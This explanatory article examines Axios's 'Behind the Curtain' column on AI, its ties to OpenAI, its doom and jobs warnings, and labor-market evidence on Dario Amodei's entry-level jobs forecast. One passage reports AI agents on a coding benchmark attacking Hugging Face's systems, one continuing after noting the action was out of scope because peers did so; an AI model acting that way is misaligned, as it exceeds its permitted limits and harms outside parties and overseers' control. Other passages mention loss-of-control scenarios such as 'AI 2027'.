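# Axios's "Behind the Curtain" column and its warnings about AI

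## What is "Behind the Curtain", and how does it write about AI?

"Behind the Curtain" is a column about politics, business and technology by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, two of the founders of the US news company Axios. VandeHei runs the company, and Allen writes its daily morning newsletter, Axios AM, which often opens with the column. Since late 2023 they have often written about artificial intelligence, mostly to warn about it. Their best-known AI piece is a May 2025 interview in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

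The column is older than Axios. VandeHei left the Washington Post in 2006 to help found Politico, a political news site, with Allen and others. The two started "Behind the Curtain" there in February 2013, and Poynter (2013), a journalism institute, was still calling it new on February 28. An early installment called President Obama "the puppet master" of the White House press corps. The Maneater, a student newspaper at the University of Missouri, described that piece as "scathing."

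VandeHei and Allen left Politico in 2016 and launched Axios with Roy Schwartz the next year. They were writing the column there by November 2023, when they said at the end of *Behind the Curtain: Myth of AI restraint* that they drew on "regular conversations with White House and congressional leaders, CEOs and top technologists."

"Behind the Curtain" uses Smart Brevity, the Axios house style of short bulleted items under labels such as "Why it matters." Axios newsletters open with a word count and a reading time, which were 2,372 words and nine minutes for the November 24, 2026, issue of *Axios AM* (Allen, 2026). Because of this style, the AI columns put doubts in a bullet or two under their own label, "Reality check" or "To be sure." Readers can always find these doubts, but the headline rarely reflects them.

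### What Axios earns from AI

Axios earns money from the technology industry it covers. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta and other technology companies had bought advertising to reach Axios's Washington readers. Cox Enterprises has owned Axios since 2022, when it bought the company in a deal that reportedly valued it at $525 million. According to Cox's announcement at the time, the founders kept a majority of Axios HQ, a separate software business that VandeHei chairs.

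Axios's closest tie is to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On January 15, 2025, the two companies announced a three-year deal. OpenAI would pay for new Axios newsrooms in four cities, and ChatGPT would answer users' questions with attributed summaries of Axios stories (Axios, 2025). By August 2026, OpenAI was funding thirteen local newsletters. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI may train its models on Axios's free articles. Neither company would tell CJR the price or whether Axios has given up the right to sue. Axios doesn't mention the deal in most of its coverage of OpenAI. VandeHei told CJR that the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and Axios has kept reporting damaging allegations against OpenAI.

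Axios also runs AI events and offers products for executives. The program for its March AI summit in Washington listed two senators, the White House science director and Meta's president (Axios, *WATCH LIVE*, 2026). Axios names Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the speakers for its AI events, on a page that also invites sponsors. In spring 2026 VandeHei started Axios C-Suite, a weekly newsletter for chief executives with "a heavy bent toward AI," according to his statement in *Axios CEO VandeHei launches CEO newsletter* (Roush, 2026). An early issue (Axios, 2026) offered advice from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His first tip was to secure AI capacity, which OpenAI sells, before supply tightened. In September Axios announced Axios Direct, a set of paid news feeds for AI models and agents. *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson,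 2026) reported that investment firms would be the first customers.

The OpenAI money gives Axios a reason to go easy on OpenAI, while the summits and newsletters give it a reason to treat AI as the most important thing happening anywhere. A frightening column makes AI seem important as effectively as an enthusiastic one does.

### From "It cannot" to "Just believe them"

*Myth of AI restraint* came out in the days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. VandeHei and Allen asked whether AI could be constrained and answered, "It cannot, experts repeatedly and emphatically told us." They argued that a company that slows down loses to a rival, that a country that slows down loses to China, and that even if both stopped, bad actors could still use open-source models. Under "Reality check" they conceded that treaties had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and saved the ozone layer, but they dismissed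 these examples in one line, arguing that AI leaves no time to build a consensus.

By early 2024 the column had moved on from whether anyone could stop AI to what it might do. *Behind the Curtain: AI's doom or boom* collected statements from the people building it. Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had issued similar warnings, while the investor Marc Andreessen promised a techno-utopia. Scott Rosenberg, Axios's managing editor for technology, said both camps believe AI is immensely powerful, and called this "a self-serving view that puts their work at the center of the universe."

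The pair could be cheerful too. In *Behind the Curtain: Your personal Ph.D. army*, from September 2024, they imagined teams of virtual experts for everyone and reported that "fans and foes" expected models with the intelligence of a Ph.D. student as soon as the following year. As in their warnings, they assumed very fast progress and pointed to agreement between opponents.

Two columns from June 2025 set out the darker case most fully. *Behind the Curtain: The scariest AI reality* is about the fact that AI companies cannot explain why their models produce particular answers. Engineers write the rules of a program like Microsoft Word. They do not write the rules of a language model. They train a network on huge amounts of text, and far too many variables lie behind each word for anyone to trace. VandeHei and Allen had good evidence for this, most of it on the record: Altman had told a summit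 that OpenAI had not solved the problem, and Amodei had written an essay about it. (They also asked ChatGPT to explain, and had a human at OpenAI check the answer.)

VandeHei and Allen said they did not mean to be alarmist, then turned to "AI 2027," a scenario they called "wholly speculative." It was written by AI researchers, some of them formerly at OpenAI, and describes rivalry with China pushing AI past human control. Ignorance of a model's inner workings does not by itself lead to that outcome. The model would also have to pursue aims its makers did not intend, and the makers' tests of its behavior would have to miss this.

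*Behind the Curtain: What if they're right?* discusses p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity. Elon Musk's estimate went as high as 20%, and the podcaster Lex Fridman's was about 10%. VandeHei and Allen asked whether readers would board a plane with such odds of crashing. Sundar Pichai of Google called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. VandeHei and Allen also wrote that at least ten people, whom they did not name, had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns.

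The September 2026 column, *Behind the Curtain: AI creators race to understand their creations*, is better supported. It names more of its sources, among them Alex Mallen of the safety organization Redwood Research and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. It could also report an incident from July, when OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read the agents' reasoning and found that one agent had written that the attack was out of scope before continuing because "peers" were doing it too.

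Two months later, the column again cited unnamed sources, and more of them. On November 22, *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027: The reckoning* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity were "unanimous" in expecting constant, disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. On November 24, *Behind the Curtain: When reality shouts* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cited conversations with "hundreds of people" and reported "shockingly wide agreement" about the dangers. It advised readers to "just believe" AI executives when they say they have built something they may not be able to control.

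### Is the builders' fear evidence?

"Behind the Curtain" repeatedly cites unnamed insiders, gives the number of people interviewed, reports that they agree, and argues that the fear felt by the people building AI should persuade the rest of us.

That argument has some merit. People inside the AI companies see models and test results months before anyone else. VandeHei (2025), in *Axios Finish Line*, wrote that he and his colleagues spend "an inordinate amount of time" with the leading companies' architets, and few reporters can match that access. Employees who speak without permission can lose their jobs, so some of what they know will only come out anonymously. The question "what if they're right?" also doesn't depend on a precise p(doom). Even if a 10% estimate were ten times too high, a 1% chance would still justify a great deal of effort.

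A warning is weaker evidence, though, if the speaker would have given it whether or not it was true. A chief executive who is raising billions of dollars wants investors to think the product will change the world, and saying it could end humanity is an effective way to convey that. Rosenberg made this point in 2024, and the later columns contain no answer to it. Resignations are better evidence, because the person gives something up. But ten departures, over several years and out of workforces of thousands, are hard to interpret without knowing how many equally well-informed people stayed and were not worried. Recruitment also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a company like Anthropic, which Amodei founded after leaving OpenAI over ethical concerns, will attract people who were already afraid.

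The plane comparison has another weakness. Airlines can calculate crash rates from past flights, but there is no such record for human extinction by AI, so a p(doom) is a judgment. The judgments in the column come from people who know and read one another. Their insider knowledge is most useful for things they can observe, such as what the newest model did in last week's tests. They are better informed about AI than most people, but they are still guessing about whether it will cause human extinction.

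Agreement among sources is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who attend the same briefings and read the same reports are not independent witnesses. VandeHei and Allen noted in June 2025 that people inside the AI companies were widely reading "AI 2027," which would produce some agreement on its own. Readers cannot check whom VandeHei and Allen called, whom they left out or how they worded the question. CJR raised a related worry when Axios launched, asking what access is worth when the people granting it may be misleading the reporter.

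VandeHei is not neutral about AI, either. He told CJR he has little time for "AI deniers," and has said that anyone who thinks AI is overhyped is "on drugs or just not using it correctly."

The column can also change who is being counted when it repeats a figure. Axios AM led on November 24 with a report by Madison Mills, who had talked to "more than two dozen sources" about unease at the top AI labs. Mills found that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. In the column published that morning, VandeHei and Allen wrote of "two dozen researchers" inside the companies who claim their AI is too powerful and uncontrollable to release. The column described all the sources as researchers and left out the view that the problem could be fixed.

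### The super-agents column

On January 19, 2025, the day before Donald Trump's inauguration, VandeHei and Allen published *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon: Ph.D.-level super-agents*, which made a claim specific enough to check. The column reported that a top company, "possibly OpenAI," would within weeks announce a breakthrough in AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Such an agent might, for example, build and deliver new payment software on request, comb thousands of sources for a financial analysis, or plan a company retreat down to the dinner booking. VandeHei and Allen had also learned that Altman would brief US officials behind closed doors on January 30.

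The evidence they showed readers was thin. Unnamed people in government and at AI companies told them that progress had been exceeding projections. Several OpenAI employees "have been telling friends they are both jazzed and spooked," but it is unclear whether this came from the employees or from the friends.

They included caveats, writing that the AI world "is full of hype" and that investors have reason to inflate small advances. They warned that agents would flop if models kept making things up, and quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on the "vague AI hype" then circulating and the many unsolved research problems. But they ended the "To be sure" passage by softening these caveats, assuring readers that sources say the coming advance is significant.

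The next day, Altman wrote on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again." He said OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, and would not deploy it the following month. He told people to cut their expectations "100x." Altman was answering viral rumors about AGI, as Nolan (2025) explained in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, and he did not mention Axios. VandeHei and Allen had promised super-agents, which is a smaller claim than AGI. Still, the post suggests that Altman, who was best placed to know, thought people were more excited than the product justified.

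In *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a “PhD-Level” Human-Tier Intelligence*, Tangermann called the column's writers "hardly neutral observers," citing Axios's partnership with OpenAI. Four days before the column appeared, OpenAI had agreed to fund Axios newsrooms, and the writers did not mention it. Nothing shows that the deal shaped what they wrote, but readers should have been told about it.

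OpenAI released an agent called Operator on January 23 as a research preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Operator could click and type on websites, and it handed control back to the user for logins and payments. On February 2 the company added deep research, an agent that searched the web for up to half an hour and then wrote a report with citations. The tip was right about the timing and the kind of product. An anonymous "AI insider" in the column had praised "the ability to do deep research" two weeks before OpenAI released its product of that name.

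The column overstated what the agents could do. Neither could design, test and deliver a working payment system. Its forecast was far too early for the winter of 2025, and Altman's post playing down expectations was a better guide to the next few weeks. By July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's systems without being told to, the column's description of software that tackles messy problems alone no longer looked fanciful.

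### The outages of November 2026

The November 2026 columns raise a different problem because they explain events that had already happened. From November 11, a run of failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded flights for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report of November 19, described the apparent causes as routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade and said AI had not caused its outage. The Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that attackers had caused them. The reporters did find an indirect connection to AI. AI tools are uncovering security flaws, organizations are rushing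 to patch them, and hurried patches break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

In their November 22 column, VandeHei and Allen stayed fairly close to this. They wrote that most of the malfunctions "appear" to have come from efforts to secure systems against future attacks. The public statements don't support "most", since officials had tied only the NSA failure to security patching, and they named no other source. But the explanation is plausible, and they hedged it with "appear".

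In the same column, VandeHei and Allen predicted 18 months of constant cyberattacks, then immediately said that they were writing "neither to forecast nor frighten." In his own column in August, VandeHei had written that he could see ahead with confidence for "six weeks tops." The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* noted that remark alongside the length of the OpenAI contract. VandeHei and Allen also presented the cyberattack prediction as something leaders say only in private, although two of their best sources spoke openly. Horacio Rozanski, who runs Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, told readers to take precautions now. Bridgewater Associates, the hedge fund, had written that it was managing money on the assumption that there was a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within a year. That estimate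 is better evidence than the unanimous view of 50 unnamed people because it gives a probability and a deadline, and Bridgewater loses money if it is badly wrong.

Two days later, in "When reality shouts," VandeHei and Allen gave the same outages a different meaning. They wrote that the builders of AI have made something they do not understand and soon may not control, that this is already "a *today* problem," and that "You see this with near-daily glitches at airports or banks." On the plainer reading, the glitches are a symptom of AI slipping out of control. Neither the companies nor the government had suggested this, and it does not fit the explanation VandeHei and Allen had given that Sunday. On a more generous reading, they meant only that AI is already causing disruption through all the patching. But that would be evidence that AI is good at finding flaws in old software, which has no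 bearing on whether it obeys its makers.

In the November 25 update to their report, Grantham-Philips and colleagues included a real cyberattack, which had breached an unclassified system at the CIA. The 50 leaders had predicted this kind of event, so it counts in favor of their forecast. The grounded flights and the trouble at Chase are still not evidence that AI is out of control.

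## What did Dario Amodei tell the column in May 2025, and how did others respond?

In *Behind the Curtain: A white-collar bloodbath*, published on May 28, 2025, Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20%. The jobs he had in mind included junior posts in technology, finance, law and consulting. He spoke to VandeHei and Allen in his San Francisco office after spending the day on stage promoting Claude 4, Anthropic's newest model. Other AI executives had shared the same fear with them, but only in private.

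US unemployment was just above 4% at the time, so the top of Amodei's range would be nearly five times as high. The word "could" doesn't specify how likely this is, and the period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, which makes the warning hard to prove wrong. Maruf reports in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview* that Amodei told CNN the next day he had no exact timeline for when people would lose these jobs to AI.

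### What Amodei said and what the writers added

The column paraphrases Amodei's jobs warning, apparently fairly, since he repeated the claim on CNN. It quotes him mostly on other points, including that most people were "unaware that this is about to happen." He expected companies to move from using AI to help workers to using it to replace them in "as little as a couple of years or less." He also described a possible future with cancer cured, the budget balanced and the economy growing 10% a year, in which "20% of people don't have jobs."

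Much of the most alarming language comes from VandeHei and Allen. They used "bloodbath" in their headline and their own sentences, but never quoted Amodei saying it. They wrote that "Amodei and others" fear employers will see the savings from AI "almost overnight" and replace people en masse, but they quoted nobody saying this. They also estimated, without giving a source or calculation, that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs" in a very short time. They said they had talked to scores of chief executives and that "every single one" was working furiously on how to displace workers with AI.

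The column also acknowledged that earlier technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed, and said the same could happen with AI. It quoted Altman, who wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable.

*Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people*, a news article Axios published on May 30, within two days of the column, did not clearly separate Amodei's words from the column's. It says Amodei "argues" that the industry must stop sugarcoating "this white-collar bloodbath," which it defines as a mass elimination of jobs, whereas VandeHei and Allen had written "possible mass elimination."

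### From better models to fewer jobs

In the column's scenario, AI companies improve their models until the models match people at more and more office tasks. Companies that had used AI to help people do their jobs (augmentation) switch to having AI agents do the work (automation). They stop creating new jobs and filling the ones people leave, and finally replace the staff they still have.

Junior staff are the most exposed because of the tasks they do. Amodei told CNN that AI was "as good as a smart college student" at summarizing documents, turning sources into a report and writing code. VandeHei and Allen cited Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, who had warned that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder" for junior programmers, paralegals and first-year lawyers.

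The move from augmentation to automation is the hardest step to establish. Duffy's *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass* reports that Amodei said about 60% of people using Anthropic's models used them for augmentation and 40% for automation, and that the automation share was growing. But those figures describe how people use a chatbot, not how many jobs it replaces. A lawyer who has Claude draft an entire contract has automated a task but still has a job. The job disappears only if AI can do most of it, or if AI saves a team so much time that the employer can manage with fewer people. Some researchers mentioned in Duffy's report expect AI to take over tasks more often than whole jobs.

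It makes sense that hiring would slow before layoffs began, because layoffs are expensive. When the security company CrowdStrike cut 500 jobs in May 2025, it expected charges of $36 million to $53 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive, or roughly $72,000 to $106,000 per job. A company that leaves a vacancy unfilled pays no severance and doesn't have to announce it. If Amodei is right, the first people to suffer will be graduates who can't find a first job, and there may be few layoffs to point to.

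The column's best evidence for this step comes from Axios. VandeHei and Allen disclosed that before Axios would approve a job, managers had to explain why AI would not be doing it. Yet a week earlier, VandeHei had written in Axios' *Wake-up call* (2025) that errors kept the company from using AI "much beyond experimentation and augmentation." Axios had made it harder to hire people before AI could do their work. An employer can slow hiring just because it expects AI to improve, although VandeHei and Allen did not say how many jobs Axios had left unfilled because of the policy.

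Employers who act on that expectation may have to change course. The May 30 Axios article was more cautious than its headline. It said that in most cases AI tools were not yet capable or reliable enough to replace office workers, and that chief executives were gambling on rapid improvement. The payments company Klarna had set out to replace staff with AI but was now hiring more customer-support workers, because customers wanted the option of talking to a person. IBM had predicted in 2023 that AI would soon be able to replace around 8,000 jobs. Two years later it had replaced a couple of hundred people in human resources, while hiring more programmers and salespeople. The article also said that many economists expected a less extreme outcome than Amodei did.

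### Did AI cause the layoffs?

VandeHei and Allen wrote that readers could already see "big, profitable companies pull back," and listed layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike that totaled about 8,000 jobs. Only CrowdStrike, which cut 500 of those jobs, had named AI as a reason.

Microsoft gave no specific reason for cutting about 6,000 jobs beyond "organizational changes," and said it would focus on reducing the number of managers, according to Virginia Business' *Microsoft to lay off about 3% of its workforce* (2025). AI may still have played some part, since Microsoft was spending $80 billion that fiscal year on data centers and other infrastructure and could have cut payroll to help pay for them. But Amodei described a different process, in which AI does the work of the people who leave.

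The column is least accurate about Walmart. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the retailer was cutting 1,500 corporate jobs "in anticipation of the big shift ahead." Axios' *Walmart plans to cut about 1,500 jobs* (2025), published a week earlier, attributed the cuts to an effort to lower expenses and speed up decisions, and did not mention AI. Walmart also said it was opening some new roles. Its executives did tell staff that technology was evolving at "an unprecedented pace," but the column presented this general remark as the reason for the cuts.

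CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, did credit AI. "AI flattens our hiring curve," he told employees in a letter quoted by CyberScoop. He also cited growing demand and the need to expand the sales and customer teams, and said CrowdStrike would keep hiring engineers and customer-facing staff. The company had other reasons to save money. It had lost $19.3 million in its latest fiscal year after making a profit the year before, and rivals had been trying to win its customers since its faulty software update disrupted millions of computers in July 2024. Kurtz's letter is good evidence that AI contributed, though an executive may prefer discussing AI to discussing a loss.

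Even if AI had caused all three rounds of layoffs, they would provide little evidence about entry-level jobs, because Microsoft was mainly trying to reduce its number of managers.

### A warning from a salesman

Allison Morrow was among the first to attack the jobs warning. In CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller*, she compared Amodei to a soda executive announcing that soda-making technology was about to ruin the global economy. She wrote that his warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA." She pointed out that he had cited no research for the 50% figure and had a new model to sell.

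Amodei had already answered part of this in the column. He said critics who accuse AI companies of "just hyping it up" should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" He argued that AI makers have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and that workers are a little better off if someone warns them. He also suggested taxing companies like his own, which he said was against his economic interest.

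This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't explain where the 50% came from. Morrow was right that the column contains no study or model behind the number. In November 2025, when *60 Minutes* asked Amodei about the charge of "safety theater," he said that people could check some of Anthropic's claims now and that others depended on the future. "We're calling it as best we can," he said, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Like a p(doom), the 50% is a personal judgment, and Amodei has no special expertise in the labor market.

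Tracey Follows, a futurist quoted by Duffy, thought the warning was partly honest and partly "reputation management." If unemployment reaches 20%, she said, Anthropic can reply that it warned everyone.

Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, went further and called fear "the ultimate sales pitch." She wrote that AI executives used to talk about threats to civilization and had since moved on to jobs and cybersecurity. Her argument is especially strong for jobs, because an employer who hears that AI could do half of its junior jobs may well buy it to save on salaries, while the risk that AI might end humanity gives no one a reason to buy it.

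Still, a warning can be true even if it is also a sales pitch. Olson's other example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic said was too dangerous to release widely. She conceded that the evidence was "unsettling," because the model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Two months later, in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*, Olson noted that Amodei and Altman had softened their job warnings as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, and she again suspected salesmanship. She may have been right both times, but if a commercial motive can explain both the warning and the reassurance, it doesn't help us decide which to believe.

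### Do the numbers fit together?

Sloan (2025) complained in *What do people do all day?*, published the day the column appeared, that the column's writers never said how many entry-level white-collar jobs there are. The government doesn't count them, so Sloan started from the 40 million Americans in professional and related occupations and guessed that a tenth held entry-level jobs. Half of those would be two million jobs, far fewer than "tens of millions."

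The guess may be too low, but it exposes a problem with the jobs warning. If two million of the roughly 170 million people in the US labor force lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by a little over one percentage point. Raising it from 4% to 10% would take about 10 million more unemployed people, and raising it to 20% would take about 27 million. If AI put all 27 million out of work by eliminating half of entry-level white-collar jobs, there would have to be 54 million such jobs to begin with, more than all the professional jobs Sloan counted. So unemployment could reach 20% only if AI also eliminated many senior or non-office jobs, or if the first losses set off a deep recession. Amodei didn't say which he expected.

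Morrow asked Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, whether the scenario's 10% growth could happen with 20% of people out of work. He said it could, but only with a jump of about 30% in labor productivity, which he called "a wildly unprecedented vision."

His figure is easy to check. Out of every 100 people in the labor force, 96 have jobs when unemployment is 4%, and 80 have jobs when it is 20%. For output to be 10% higher, those 80 people must produce 1.10 times what the 96 did, so output per worker must rise by 32% (1.10 × 96/80 = 1.32). Sojourner said productivity grew by only 2% to 3% when computers spread through offices in the 1980s and 1990s.

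The 32% figure applies if everything happens in one year. Amodei allowed up to five years, but he also spoke of 10% growth every year. If unemployment rose to 20% over five years while the economy grew at that rate, output per worker would have to rise by about 14% a year and nearly double. That yearly rate is still about five times the top of Sojourner's range.

The jobs warning is easier to believe without the economic boom. If unemployment reached 20% and output stayed the same, output per worker would need to rise by 20%. Over five years, that is under 4% a year, which is fast but not wildly so. Sojourner's objection is therefore strong against mass unemployment amid spectacular growth, but much weaker against mass unemployment in a stagnant economy. The stagnant economy is also the worse outcome, since there would be no new wealth to share with people who lost their jobs.

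### The argument from history

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban replied to the column within hours. He wrote on Bluesky that there were once more than two million secretaries, as well as people employed just to take dictation, and that they were "the original white collar displacements." He predicted that new companies would create new jobs and that total employment would rise. Cuban could be right about total employment and Amodei about entry-level jobs, because the new jobs might go to other people. But a rise in total employment would be very hard to reconcile with unemployment of 10–20%.

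Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, became Amodei's most persistent critic. At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs. Amodei called the accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

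Huang made his economic case more carefully to VandeHei and Allen, who published it on July 14 as Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*. He granted that Amodei would be "absolutely correct" if people had no new ideas, because a fixed amount of work would need fewer workers as each got more done. But he argued that people have always found more to do. When machines took over much of the work on farms, he said, it wasn't as if "everybody ran out of work." He expected some people to lose their jobs and many more jobs to appear. Asked about long-haul truckers, he suggested that trucks could drive themselves between cities while the drivers took short routes and slept at home, but he didn't say whether there would be enough short routes for all of them.

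Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in the same column that starting a conversation about entry-level jobs was "a matter of pragmatism" and that AI companies had an obligation to be transparent. Clark thus defended Amodei's decision to speak but did not answer Huang's argument.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, had given a better answer in May. He told Duffy that the economy has always created new jobs, but that this time "intelligent machines will be able to do the new jobs as well," and will probably learn them faster than people do. A tractor, by contrast, could not take the factory job that a farmworker moved to. According to VandeHei and Allen, Huang agrees that AI will soon be smarter than humans. If he does, he needs to explain why employers would give the new work to people. Amodei, also on CNN, answered that people had adapted to earlier technologies,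 but this one looked faster, broader and harder to adapt to. Even if Huang is right about the long run, many people could spend years out of work before the new jobs appear.

Huang also disputed Amodei's claim that a warning can only help workers. In May 2026 he said that scaring graduates away from software engineering would be "hurtful" if the country ended up needing more engineers than ever (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). That July, in the video version of "Behind the Curtain," he called the idea that AI will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense," though Amodei's claim had been narrower. Huang has his own reasons to be reassuring, since Nvidia is a major supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, 2026) and sells more chips if people aren't afraid to use AI. He has also given young people the kind of advice he now objects to. In 2024 he said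 more than once that AI would make programming less important to learn, and he recommended fields such as biology and farming instead (Thubron, *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*).

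## Has the jobs warning come true so far?

The warning has not come true so far, but the period Amodei gave runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so more than three years remain. US unemployment was 4.0%, or 6.9 million people, in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). A rate of 10% would mean 17 million people unemployed, and 20% about twice that, at 34 million.

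The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, pointed out that the rate fell that month because people had left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. About 5.5 million people outside the labor force wanted a job in November, but counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 7%, still below the level Amodei warned of.

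The claim about half of entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to check because there is no official count of such jobs. Amodei also didn't say whether he meant half of the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would have existed without AI. The closest available measures are unemployment among recent graduates and the number of young people working in occupations where AI could do most of the work.

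The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the unemployment rate for recent graduates, people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, at 5.2% from July to September 2026, the lowest in over a year. According to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report, the rate had risen from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. Randal Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, found that graduates lost their advantage over the average worker in early 2019, before both the pandemic and ChatGPT. But most of the rise came later. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts the increase at 1.6 percentage points in the three years to early 2026.

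### What executives told Axios

VandeHei and Allen's later evidence for the jobs warning came mostly from employers. In September 2025, VandeHei wrote in Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* that he and Allen had talked privately with 20 chief executives the week before, and that every one was "reducing their hiring ambitions" because of AI. He also cited public statements by Jim Farley of Ford, who expected AI to replace "literally half" of US white-collar workers, and Andy Jassy of Amazon, who expected it to shrink his company's corporate workforce within a few years.

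In October, in *Behind the Curtain: How an AI job apocalypse unfolds*, VandeHei and Allen reported that Amazon was cutting 14,000 white-collar jobs, that JPMorgan and Walmart planned to slow hiring, and that all three had cited AI. They also described Mercor, which pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI models to do similar work, and which investors had just valued at $10 billion. They said the news matched private comments from chief executives that "almost every company" planned to slow hiring soon and to run with far fewer people later.

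Chief executives know their companies' hiring plans months before any statistic can reflect them, so these conversations were worth reporting. But 20 executives who talk to Axios are not a representative sample of American employers, so their accounts can't support a claim about almost every company. Without numbers for the reduced "ambitions," nobody can check whether the companies hired less than they otherwise would have.

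A private remark can't establish that AI is the reason for a job cut either. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any job cut, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. She added that AI is expensive and layoffs can offset the cost. Meta let nearly 8,000 people go in 2026 after projecting at least $125 billion in capital spending on AI that year.

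### Young workers in exposed jobs

The executives' remarks fit the data well for one group of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. They then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

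Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed jobs showed no comparable gap.

This shortfall is a serious problem for people starting their careers, but it is still far from the loss of half the jobs that Amodei warned about. At the past year's pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. It would have to grow almost twice as fast to reach 50% by then. Even a 50% shortfall would be relative to other young workers, which is a weaker result than half the jobs disappearing.

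There is less sign of layoffs. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) combined unemployment insurance claims with measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026, which they say agrees with national estimates from the Budget Lab at Yale. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, and rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. These figures largely exclude new graduates, though, because people generally need to have worked recently to claim.

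In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They chose the summer because that is when most graduates start looking for work. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the result. The survey includes few people in this group, so it could miss a moderate effect, but probably not a collapse.

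### Why total unemployment has barely moved

Junior hiring can fall sharply without much effect on total national employment, because junior workers are a small part of the workforce. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of workers, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among those workers therefore removed at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of that loss, so employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9% overall.

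Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap came from fewer hires, not from young workers leaving or losing exposed jobs at a higher rate. Laid-off workers usually become unemployed, but a graduate who would have filled a junior post left vacant may take a worse job instead, which leaves the unemployment rate unchanged.

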